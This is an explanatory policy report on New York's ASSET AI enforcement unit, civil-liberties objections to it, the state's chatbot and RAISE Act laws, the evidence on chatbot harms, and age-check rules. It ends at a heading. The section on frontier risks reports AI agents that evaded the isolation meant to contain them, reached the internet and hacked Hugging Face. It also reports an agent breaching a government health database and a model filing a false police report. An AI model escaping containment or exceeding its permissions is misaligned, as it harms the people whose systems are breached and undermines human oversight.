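# Civil-liberties objections to the New York Attorney General's AI enforcement unit (ASSET)

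## What is the ASSET unit, and what does Reclaim The Net object to?

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit enforces New York's laws on artificial intelligence (AI) within the state Attorney General's office. Attorney General Letitia James announced it on 17 November 2026. The attorney general is the state's elected chief legal officer and can investigate companies and sue them on the state's behalf. Several recent AI laws rely on the office for enforcement. The two most relevant here are a law that restricts what chatbots may do, mainly to protect children, and a law that requires the companies behind the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

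Reclaim The Net, a website that campaigns for free speech and privacy online, published its objection to the unit six days after the announcement. It says the state's tools include age checks, secret reports and expansive new powers.

### The announcement

James gave the unit a wide focus, which her weekly newsletter, *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026), lists as data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. The item appears between the arrest of a Bronx broker accused of real estate scams and a ban on a Syracuse landlord, which suggests she wants people to see the unit as consumer protection extended to new technology.

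The unit belongs to the Economic Justice Division, the part of the office that polices business conduct. Cristy Phillips, formerly the division's special counsel, leads it. The unit will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which handles online privacy and consumer cases, and will advise the office's other divisions and bureaus on AI. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), it will also lead enforcement of the state's law on advanced AI models, draft new policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

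It is unclear how much of this the unit can do soon. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local news report from Fingerlakes1.com, says the office is still building the team, and neither that report nor StateScoop's gives a headcount or budget. The Fingerlakes1.com report describes fraud as a main focus of the unit. James's office had earlier warned about investment scams that use AI-generated impersonations of celebrities, and had encouraged industry workers to report unsafe practices through its whistleblower process. Members of the public can also submit complaints.

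In the announcement, James said that new technologies "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy". She is worried about companies and fraudsters who misuse personal information. Reclaim The Net also campaigns for privacy, but it is worried about what people must hand over, and to whom, when the state tries to protect them.

The unit also arrives during a separate dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in 2025, and a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override some of them. StateScoop reported that James joined a bipartisan coalition of officials who opposed federal limits on the states. That dispute is over which government should make the rules, while a civil-liberties objection is about how the rules affect people and would apply equally to an identical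 federal law.

### The laws the unit will enforce

The unit will lead enforcement of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027. The act applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models above a set threshold of computing power, and puts the heaviest duties on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. As first signed, it requires large developers to write, publish and follow detailed plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. They must also report critical safety incidents, which are serious events involving a frontier model. The attorney general enforces the act, but these reports go to DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that also registers large frontier developers.

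Governor Kathy Hochul signed the newer law, which covers chatbots, on 28 October 2026 as Bill S9051B/A10379C. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features". These range from outputs that promote suicide or depict sexually explicit conduct to flattery and suggestions that the chatbot is human. A company may not provide these features to a New York user unless it has established that the user is not a minor.

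Despite the word "companion", the law covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts chatbots for a business's internal use, and those for customer service, research or technical assistance if they cannot respond on other topics. A general-purpose assistant appears to be covered, though no court or regulator has yet ruled on this.

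The legislature's final passage of the bill was unanimous, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supported it. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and James, who will enforce the chatbot law, helped them develop it.

Sources disagree on its starting date. The printed bill gives 1 January 2027, as do two reports from the day of the signing, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026, for the Associated Press) and *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse, for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). But Fingerlakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, which summarizes the attorney general's release, gives June 2027. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, had noted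 the conflict by 30 October and pointed to an approval memo attached to the bill that might change the date. New York governors often use such memos to record amendments that the legislature has agreed to in return for a signature. A delay agreed in that way would explain the June date, but the printed bill still has January.

The press accounts of the release also mention several older or more general laws:

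- A law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, covers systems that simulate a human relationship. As Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, explains, providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and must have a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- The state's general law on deceptive business practices applies to AI companies as it does to any other business. A recent amendment, the FAIR Business Practices Act, extended it to unfair and abusive conduct, and Orrick (2026), a law firm, notes that only the attorney general may bring claims of that new kind.
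- Data security law requires businesses to safeguard the personal information they hold.
- Other laws prohibit the harmful distribution of intimate images, including images that someone has made or altered with AI.
- The Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI in place of human performers.

Both accounts of the release omit two laws that a critic might expect to see. The SAFE for Kids Act regulates addictive social media feeds for minors, and the Stop Hiding Hate Act requires large social media companies to disclose how they moderate hate speech and certain other content. The omission of the Stop Hiding Hate Act is some evidence against the view that the ASSET unit monitors what people post on social media. The omission of the SAFE for Kids Act means less than it seems to, because the chatbot law borrows that act's rules on age assurance (any method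 of establishing whether a user is an adult, such as checking an identity document or estimating age from a face). The act therefore affects the unit's work whether or not James mentioned it.

### What Reclaim The Net published

Reclaim The Net is an advocacy outlet, and its tracker of bills that affect speech and privacy lists the chatbot law among those it opposes. The Tech Oversight Project supports the bill. Neither group's position is a reason to dismiss its arguments, but facts about the laws should come from the text of the laws.

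Reclaim The Net makes its case in three articles from November 2026. Cindy Harper wrote about the chatbot law on 9 November. Dan Frieth wrote about the RAISE Act on 13 November and the ASSET unit on 23 November.

Frieth's article on the unit is mostly description, and much of it reads like an ordinary news report. Its objection comes through in the subheading, the choice of facts and the quotation marks around "safety", which invite the reader to doubt that safety is the real purpose but offer no argument that could be checked against a statute. The two earlier articles contain the explicit arguments. Together, the three articles make four claims specific enough to test.

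### The four claims

**Adults must prove their age.** The law's operative section bars the restricted features for every user in New York unless the user is not known to be a minor and the company has used a permitted method to determine this. A company that wants to offer these features to adults therefore has to check adults too, although the law's title refers to features "considered unsafe for minors" and Levy described a prohibition that applies when a chatbot interacts with a child under 18. Whether this amounts to making adults prove their age to use a chatbot depends on whether companies will offer a version without the restricted features to people who decline the check, and on how much a person must reveal to pass it.

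**The chatbot rules are a speech code.** A speech code is a set of rules about what may be expressed, rather than how a product must work. The statute calls its twelve categories "design features", but it defines nine of them by the outputs a chatbot generates, including outputs "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions". Bot Mutiny compared the bill with the governor's press release and found that the release left out flattery, personal opinions and the optimization of user engagement. Flattery and opinions are among the categories that look most like regulation of expression, and least like the protections against self-harm and sexual content that made the bill popular. The legal question is whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, and if so, whose.

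**Safety reports are kept from the public.** This objection concerns the RAISE Act, and it is true of only some documents. The act requires developers to publish their safety practices, but it exempts certain reports from the Freedom of Information Law, New York's public records law, so members of the public cannot obtain them by request. Judging the objection requires knowing which reports are exempt, why, and who in government can still read them. The narrower charge that the public may not see the reports on the most serious events needs a proper answer.

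**The attorney general gains broad new powers.** Some of this authority is clearly new, since the chatbot law lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation and add to the list of restricted features by regulation. Some predates both the unit and the chatbot law. According to Mitrani, the 2025 law on AI companions already allowed penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which is not specifically about AI, may grant the broadest authority. Orrick notes that it removed a limit, set by state courts, that had confined the attorney general to practices aimed at consumers or affecting the public at large.

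### Objections to the unit and objections to the laws

Very little of this is about the ASSET unit. Harper and Frieth set out their explicit arguments, which were against statutes, on 9 and 13 November, before James announced the unit on the 17th. If James disbanded the unit, companies would still have to check ages before offering restricted features, the exemption from the Freedom of Information Law would still stand, and the attorney general could still bring every case she can bring now. Neither press account of the release describes any legal power that the unit has and the office lacked before. The confidentiality of incident reports is even less connected to the unit, because the legislature wrote the exemption and DIGIT, which is in a different department, receives the reports.

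The unit does make it more likely that someone will use these powers. A law without staff to enforce it can go unenforced for years, and understaffing is common in this field. StateScoop cites a November survey by an association of state chief information officers in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The comparison is loose because the survey concerns officials who direct AI initiatives within state government, not prosecutors. Still, anyone who thinks the chatbot law is bad has some reason to dislike a team whose job includes enforcing it. On the other hand, specialists may choose their cases more carefully than generalists would, which matters because a law this broadly worded leaves much to the enforcer's judgment.

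The unit itself is open to the objection that it adds to the roles held by James's office, giving a single elected official a lot of influence over one area of law. The office helped develop the chatbot bill. The finished law lets the same office write the regulations, requires it to run a website for complaints, and leaves it to decide whom to sue. Now a unit within the office will also draft further policy proposals. None of this is improper, and attorneys general often help write the laws they enforce. The office must also go to court to obtain penalties or an order to stop. Of the four claims, only the one about new powers comes close to this objection.

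The unit's work on investment scams, data security and intimate images relies on laws that don't involve age checks or confidential reports on frontier models. Someone could therefore agree with everything Harper wrote about the chatbot law, want it repealed, and still be glad that the attorney general has hired people who understand how faked celebrity endorsements work.

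## What harms is the unit meant to prevent, and how strong is the evidence?

Supporters of the ASSET unit and the laws it will enforce want to protect minors from chatbots and consumers from AI-assisted fraud and misuse of their data, and to reduce severe risks from frontier models. James said the unit would ensure that new technologies "are developed safely and for the benefit of all New Yorkers", StateScoop reported.

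Few people would object to any of that. The evidence is harder to settle, because showing that a harm is real doesn't show that AI caused it or that a given law would prevent it. The evidence that AI was the cause is clearest for frontier models and most disputed for chatbots, which New York restricts most. Supporters have offered little evidence on whether their remedies would work.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

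Common Sense Media, an advocacy group concerned with children and technology, helped develop the chatbot law. Its fact sheet for legislators, *Advanced AI Chatbots Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, presents the stories of four young people as proof of "real-world harm to kids". The two best known are Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google, because of its ties to the company. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had pushed her son to kill himself. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The federal court in Florida then dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the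 parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The settlement therefore left the central question unanswered. A company may settle because it expects to lose or only because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, and since the terms are secret, an outsider can't tell which reason applied here. Legislators still gave the settlement some weight. When the State Senate's technology committee approved the chatbot bill a month later, the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) mentioned the settlements as background. It said, in careful wording, that minors had used the chatbots in "seemingly dangerous, and in some instances fatal, ways".

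Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that OpenAI had technology that could have cut such conversations off. The company used it to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Maria Raine was later among the parents whose public accounts gave the New York bill urgency, Hoodline (2026) reported.

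OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, the company wrote that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected in particular to OpenAI's argument that Raine had broken its terms of use by engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

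OpenAI points to its 100 referrals, while the parents allege that ChatGPT brought up suicide at twelve times the rate their son did, a figure repeated in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026). Both figures could be accurate. A message that urges someone to call a crisis line may well mention suicide, so a count of mentions doesn't separate good replies from bad ones. But 100 good replies don't excuse a few that explained a suicide method, if ChatGPT sent any. The content and order of the messages matter more than either figure, and a court that reads the full record can judge them far better than anyone working from press reports.

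Raine's history also only partly helps OpenAI. It makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but safeguards are meant to protect teenagers who already have suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot can make an existing risk worse.

A California court has grouped the Raine case with other claims against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a procedural step that does not indicate who is right. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits. One of the newest suits involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that ChatGPT had led his son to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. The families and OpenAI were still litigating in December 2026.

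The number of lawsuits, 33, is weak evidence that AI companions contribute to teenage suicide. Common Sense Media found that nearly three quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, so most teenagers who die by suicide will have used one even if companions have no effect. The chat records are better evidence because they can show a chatbot responding badly to a particular child at a particular moment.

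Some supporters make much stronger claims. New York State Senate material from the bill's introduction says that companion chatbots "have led to tragic outcomes", and the Tech Oversight Project wrote that chatbots "are driving young people to self-harm, disordered eating, and suicide". Both statements say that chatbots cause harm, but neither the Setzer case nor the Raine case has produced a finding that supports them.

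The bill's drafters seem to have known that causation would be hard to prove. The January 2026 version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to do something self-destructive and the user then did it, courts would have presumed that the chatbot "caused or contributed to the injury" unless the company showed otherwise. In their press accounts of the signed law, Gioino and Levy mention only lawsuits by the attorney general. Such a presumption may be reasonable, since the company holds most of the evidence, but it decides who loses when the evidence is unclear without making the evidence clearer.

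### What surveys of teenagers can show

When Governor Hochul signed the chatbot law, her office cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, Gioino reported. Common Sense Media gives similar figures in its fact sheet, dated to 2025, and describes the second group as using companions "regularly". That group includes teenagers who use companions only a few times a month, so readers who take "regularly" to mean daily will overestimate the problem.

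The fact sheet also says that a third of teenagers found these interactions as satisfying as those with real-life friends, and that a third reported discomfort with something about a chatbot's behavior. The first figure could reflect harm or benefit, since a chatbot may compete with the friends a teenager already has, or make a teenager with no one to talk to less lonely. The second figure could include anything from an odd joke to a sexual advance.

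Common Sense Media believes the bigger risk is that chatbots can "displace real relationships". It argues that they speed up attachment by mirroring emotions, validating whatever the user says and always being available. This is plausible. To test it, researchers would need to follow young people over time and compare heavy users with similar teenagers who use chatbots little, since lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots in the first place. Researchers could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning some teenagers a chatbot with fewer emotional features and comparing how the groups fared.

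The fact sheet doesn't describe any study of that kind. The resources it recommends to legislative staff include an opinion article by the group's chief executive and James, product risk assessments, lawsuits, testimony, polling and the group's own research on teenage use. The fact sheet also doesn't present any findings that chatbots are beneficial or have no effect, which is normal for a document written to win votes. It states the case for the law fairly but is a poor guide to the overall research on chatbots and mental health.

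The group's tests of the products are more useful. It found, in some cases working with Stanford researchers, that companion chatbots "easily produce" explicit sexual content, harmful stereotypes and dangerous advice. Because the testers were looking for failures, the results don't show how often ordinary users run into them, but they do show that the safeguards were weak. For some restricted features that may be all the evidence a legislator needs, because sexual role-play with a 13-year-old is wrong whether or not a later study can measure the damage. But the case for banning flattery or personal opinions depends on their effects.

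The survey may also be narrower than the law. It asked about AI companions, while the January 2026 version of the bill applied to any "advanced chatbot". The signed law covers AI companions, but its definition appears broad enough to include general-purpose assistants. Common Sense Media argues for including these assistants because even more young people use them and they can produce the same harms. It says children who start with homework and drift into personal topics may come to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The lawsuits give this some support. Raine used ChatGPT, and so did Habib, who began with schoolwork in 2023, according to Focal News.

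### Would restricting chatbot features help?

New York already had a milder remedy in its 2025 law on AI companions. The law requires providers to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). James at the time called the stories of people whom chatbots had encouraged to hurt themselves "heartbreaking".

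In its defense in the Raine case, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If it did, referrals alone are not enough for some users, since he still died, and it makes sense to look at what else the chatbot was doing between referrals. This is one of the better arguments for trying to restrict features as well, but it isn't evidence that these particular restrictions would work.

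The link is closest for the ban on outputs that promote suicide or self-harm, since this is the conduct the Raines allege. Even there, the ban's effect depends heavily on whether a company can identify which users are minors and reliably stop its model from producing such outputs. OpenAI had other reasons to prevent them before New York acted. On the day the Raines sued, it published plans to improve how it blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach, Bloomberg Government reported. The threat of penalties could speed up that work, but the technical problem is unsolved and would still be difficult.

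Other restrictions could reduce some harms and increase others. Unless the company had established that the user was an adult, the January version of the bill would have barred its chatbot from using anything the user had disclosed about their mental health more than twelve hours earlier. According to Gioino, the signed law still prevents a chatbot from bringing up a child's private health details from past chats or asking unprompted emotional questions. This could make a chatbot feel less like an intimate friend, as intended. It could also keep a chatbot from checking on a teenager who mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before, depending on how the attorney general's regulations treat such cases.

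Opponents are more worried about what young people would lose. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, argues that an earlier version of the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. This is probably too strong if companies offer minors a version without the restricted features, but more accurate if they find such a version too costly or legally risky to build and shut minors out. The law's vague wording makes a shutout more likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined and that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behavior begins.

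California took a different approach in September 2026 with a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. These requirements produce evidence as the law is applied. New York's law bans a list of features first, so legislators will learn which ones were worth banning only if someone collects the evidence afterwards.

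### Fraud and misuse of personal data

The case for the unit's consumer work begins with scams. AI makes it easier to write convincing messages, copy a voice or fake a video. Victims lose money, so a long-term study isn't needed to establish that fraud is harmful.

Estimating how much of the loss is due to AI is much harder. StateScoop's account of the announcement gave no estimate of losses, in New York or nationally. A national fraud total wouldn't show AI's share, because victims who report a scam often can't tell whether AI wrote the message. Policymakers need an estimate of the *extra* loss that AI makes possible. This is smaller than the total loss from fraud involving AI, since some people who lost money to a faked video would have lost it to an ordinary advertisement.

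Uncertainty about how much AI worsens fraud matters less than the uncertainty about chatbots, because fraud is already illegal and the unit can stop a scam without proving that AI made it worse. Investigators who understand the technology should be better at recognizing fakes and tracing the services behind them. The main doubt is whether they can reach the people responsible, since many scammers are anonymous or abroad, which makes them harder for a state attorney general to sue than a company with a known address.

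One such company is Instacart, a grocery delivery service. In January 2026 James was investigating it for allegedly charging shoppers significantly different prices for the same product, according to Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026). The allegation is easier to check than most claims about AI, because investigators can compare what shoppers paid for the same product. That comparison would not by itself show whether the practice was unlawful.

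On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, other than New York's, sued OpenAI in a test of how far ordinary consumer law reaches. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. The states also accuse it of collecting and using children's data without proper consent. OpenAI has replied that it already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model.

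The states behind the eight lawsuits coordinated, hired the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the suits should count as closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations. No court had ruled on them when Bernard and Hendrix wrote, four days after the filing.

These suits depend little on the disputed link between chatbots and suicide. A state can win on deception by showing that OpenAI misled people about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. The data claims are simpler still, because collecting a child's data without the consent the law requires is itself the violation, and an order to delete the data is a fitting remedy. The unit's consumer work therefore has the strongest basis of its three aims, even though no one can reliably estimate AI's share of the losses.

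### Severe risks from frontier models

The RAISE Act is meant to prevent harms on a different scale. When the act was signed, the New York State Senate announcement quoted the International AI Safety Report, whose advisers come from 30 countries. The report warned that near-future systems may result in "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" and in society losing control of general-purpose AI. At the time, the argument rested mostly on forecasts.

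By the autumn of 2026 the evidence also included some actual events. In July OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could conduct cyberattacks. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) uses the incident to show that serious risks can arise inside a company before the public sees a model.

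Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other incidents. In one, an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. In another, a model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A complaint presents only one side, and the plaintiffs want to alarm a judge, but they cite reports by the BBC and ABC News for these incidents.

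The cause is much less disputed here than in the chatbot cases, because establishing that AI agents broke into Hugging Face doesn't depend on reconstructing a teenager's state of mind. People still made the break-in possible by removing safeguards and relying on isolation that failed, and companies can change such decisions. The incidents are also small compared with a biological attack. They make it more believable that developers can lose control of capable systems, but they provide little evidence about how likely the worst outcomes are.

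The RAISE Act probably would not have prevented any of this. Its duties don't begin until January 2027, and companies would report an incident only after it happened. Reporting might still help if officials spot a pattern or other companies learn from a failure before they repeat it. The benefit also depends on what companies would have disclosed anyway, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the Hugging Face incident without the act requiring it.

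A more basic limit is that companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, OpenAI did not discover the July incident until days after it happened. If the act reduces risk, it may do so more by requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans than by requiring incident reports. A company that has promised in writing to contain and monitor its internal tests has a reason to check that the containment works, particularly when the attorney general can sue if it breaks the promise.

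## Will adults have to prove their age to use a chatbot?

The chatbot law does not require anyone to prove their age before using a chatbot, but companies must establish that a user is an adult before giving them any of the restricted features. An adult in New York who refuses every age check can still use a general-purpose assistant if the company offers a version without those features. But Reclaim The Net is right that the law affects adults, and many adults would consider some of the restricted features, such as remembering what they said last week, a normal part of an assistant.

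### Which chatbots the law covers

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines "covered AI companion" broadly enough to include almost every modern chatbot, whether text or voice. The systems that New York's 2025 law regulates for simulating human relationships are only one example. A product need not be designed or marketed as a friend to be covered, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, a commentary on the law. Unlike the RAISE Act, the chatbot law has no size or revenue threshold, so a two-person startup has the same duties as OpenAI.

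Those duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever provides the chatbot to the user. A retailer that runs its own chat window on another company's model is an operator, and Brinsa warns such businesses not to assume that compliance is their supplier's responsibility.

The exemptions for customer service, for research or technical assistance, and for internal business use are narrow. Each applies only if the company makes the chatbot available "solely" for that purpose. The first two also require that the chatbot be unable to discuss anything else. That requirement is hard to meet because many customer service chatbots run on general models that a persistent user can lead off topic. An airline's chatbot is exempt if all it can do is rebook flights, but the airline may lose the exemption if customers can get it to discuss other subjects. It is unclear whether "unable" means that the chatbot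 never goes off topic or only that the company took reasonable steps to prevent it. General-purpose assistants don't meet the requirement, since companies sell them as able to discuss anything. The internal exemption doesn't have this requirement, so an employer can give its staff a general assistant for their work.

The Business Council called the definition overly broad in a memo of 9 May, Bloomberg Government reported. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, according to Brinsa. This is a fair reading of the definition. A coding assistant gives technical assistance, but it is covered if it will also chat about the weekend. Coverage affects the company only if the product has a restricted feature, though, and a coding tool that doesn't flatter its users or recall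 their personal lives may have little to switch off.

The law protects people who are physically in New York, including visitors but not New Yorkers who are traveling out of state. A company that wants to treat New York differently from other states will therefore need some idea of where its users are.

### Why the check reaches adults

A company may provide restricted features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used a permitted method to determine this.

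On its own, the first condition would be easy to satisfy. A user is a covered minor only if the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is under 18. A company that never asked about age would know of few minors and could offer the features to nearly everyone, so rules of this kind give companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

The second condition removes that reason, because a company must apply a permitted method before it turns the features on, however little it knows about the user. It can't pick out the minors without also checking adults. The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that the law "effectively shifts the burden toward affirmative age assurance" despite its "actual knowledge" wording. The governor's office reads the law the same way. According to its press release, which Bot Mutiny quotes, a company must have "first confirmed the user is not a minor" before it offers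 anyone the features.

The two conditions fit together awkwardly, and the Business Council objected to the combination in an earlier version of the bill. The second condition would probably require companies to check users, because the methods it accepts are ways of finding out whether a person is a minor or an adult. A company could argue that it can comply without checking anyone, since the condition, read literally, requires it to determine that the user is not someone it knows to be a minor.

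"Actual knowledge" still has a purpose. It protects a company that carries out a proper check and gets the wrong answer, and the protection ends if the company later learns the truth:

| User | Does the company know the user is a minor? | Has a permitted check found the user to be an adult? | May the company provide restricted features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who passes a check | No | Yes | Yes |
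| Adult who declines a check | No | No | No |
| 17-year-old who passes by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same 17-year-old, once the company learns their age | Yes | Yes | No |

The last case could be troublesome because teenagers often mention their age and homework in conversation, and it isn't clear that a company "knows" what a user typed to a chatbot if no employee read it. The text doesn't settle this, so the attorney general or a court will have to decide.

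### Check everyone, or remove the features?

A company can check ages or remove the restricted features for everyone in New York. It can also leave the features off at first and check only the people who ask for them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, recommended this approach for social media in its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), on the draft rules for the SAFE for Kids Act. It urged the state to have platforms turn addictive feeds off for all users and determine a user's age only when that user asks to turn them on. The chatbot law leaves room for the same approach because it restricts the features, not the opening of an account. Adults would then face a check only if they wanted the features. Few may ask for a chatbot that claims to have emotions, but a lot of people like one that remembers them.

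However, the law doesn't require companies to do this. A company might decide that one age check at sign-up is cheaper than running two versions of its product, and it would be free to turn away anyone who declined. Under the SAFE for Kids Act, by contrast, a platform can't exclude a minor just because a parent hasn't consented to an addictive feed, and it has to let the minor see the available content without that feed, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's summary. The chatbot law has no equivalent rule for minors or for adults who decline a check. It also has no exception for parental consent, so a New York parent may allow a 16-year-old to use an addictive feed but not a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

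Adults may therefore have to prove their age to use some chatbots at all. The statute doesn't require this, but companies might choose it in response to the law, especially since they could be penalized for each violation. Reclaim The Net's objection would then be accurate in practice for those products.

If a company offers a version without the restricted features, how much an unverified adult loses depends on how broadly one reads the restrictions. Few people would want a chatbot that urges them to keep secrets from their family. But another restricted category covers outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, "prompted or unprompted". A broad reading could include telling an adult which of two cover letters is better. The company might be able to comply by having the chatbot compare the letters against stated criteria instead of expressing a preference, which would be clumsy but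 still useful.

The law restricts "design features". Under a narrow reading, a company has to remove only what it deliberately built, such as a character with feelings or a memory for personal details, and an unverified adult keeps a fairly good assistant. Under a broader reading, a single bad output could violate the law. Brinsa, drawing on an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the definition applies to behavior "at any point" in an interaction and doesn't expressly require a pattern. In one of the Forum's examples, a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of them. A regulator could treat that reply as flattery, which the law restricts, or as ordinary kindness.

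The phrase "design features" supports the narrow reading, but most of the categories describe outputs, which supports the broad one. A company that fears the broad reading will probably give its unverified version a formal tone and limited memory. Brinsa writes that "every user gets the child's version until proven an adult", and how much adults mind will depend on how bad that version is.

### Which age checks count

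The chatbot law borrows its permitted methods from the rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, and lets the attorney general add more rules specifically for chatbots. James's office released the final SAFE for Kids rules on 28 July 2026. They don't prescribe a technology. ZwillGen describes three broad kinds of method, and a company may choose among them:

- **Age estimation** analyzes a physical or behavioral characteristic, for example from a selfie, a short video or an audio recording.
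- **Age inference** draws a conclusion from verified information other than the user's own statement of age. This could be the user's existing activity on the platform, or information associated with a validated email address or phone number.
- **Age verification** confirms age from government identification, such as a driver's license or passport, or from an official records source.

PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) lists a similar range of methods: government ID, an image or video, and cross-checks of an email address and phone number. Companies must offer at least one method that does not require government ID, and the same applies to appeals, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a post on a law-firm blog.

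Some adults will have to do less than the word "prove" suggests. A person who has used the same email address for twenty years might only need to confirm that it is theirs. Someone who has a new address and looks young could fail the easier checks and have to show a passport.

The rules also set accuracy standards. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, from a trade publication, lists the largest share of minors that a method may mistake for adults:

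| Age of the minor | Maximum share passed as adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

A method that barely meets the standard would let through 15% of 17-year-olds, but no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13. These percentages exclude inconclusive results and people who refuse to provide data. The method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it, and an accredited third party must test and certify it every year.

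For adults, the more important error is the opposite one, mistaking an adult for a minor. Reducing one error usually increases the other. A company that estimates age from faces can stop more 16-year-olds by requiring users to look well over 18, but it will then also stop many 20-year-olds. Inside Privacy reports that certification also involves testing for false negatives and inconclusive results. Even so, young adults are most likely to need a second way to prove their age, while a 60-year-old may hardly notice the check.

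If the rules are not in effect, section 1804(1) of the chatbot law requires, as a fallback, a "reasonable age assurance method" that reasonably guards against circumvention and limits how much of the collected information the company keeps. A company may accept a user's own word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult, which rules out the cheap and familiar "I am over 18" checkbox.

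Under the fallback, the company must also offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company. LaCasse reported that one method must not rely on government ID, but the "or" makes the requirement weaker than that. A company could offer two checks that both need a passport, as long as an outside contractor runs one of them and passes on only the result. The user would be anonymous to the chatbot company but not to the contractor, and an adult without ID could not pass either check. The SAFE for Kids rules are better because they require an option without ID.

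### An example from Buffalo

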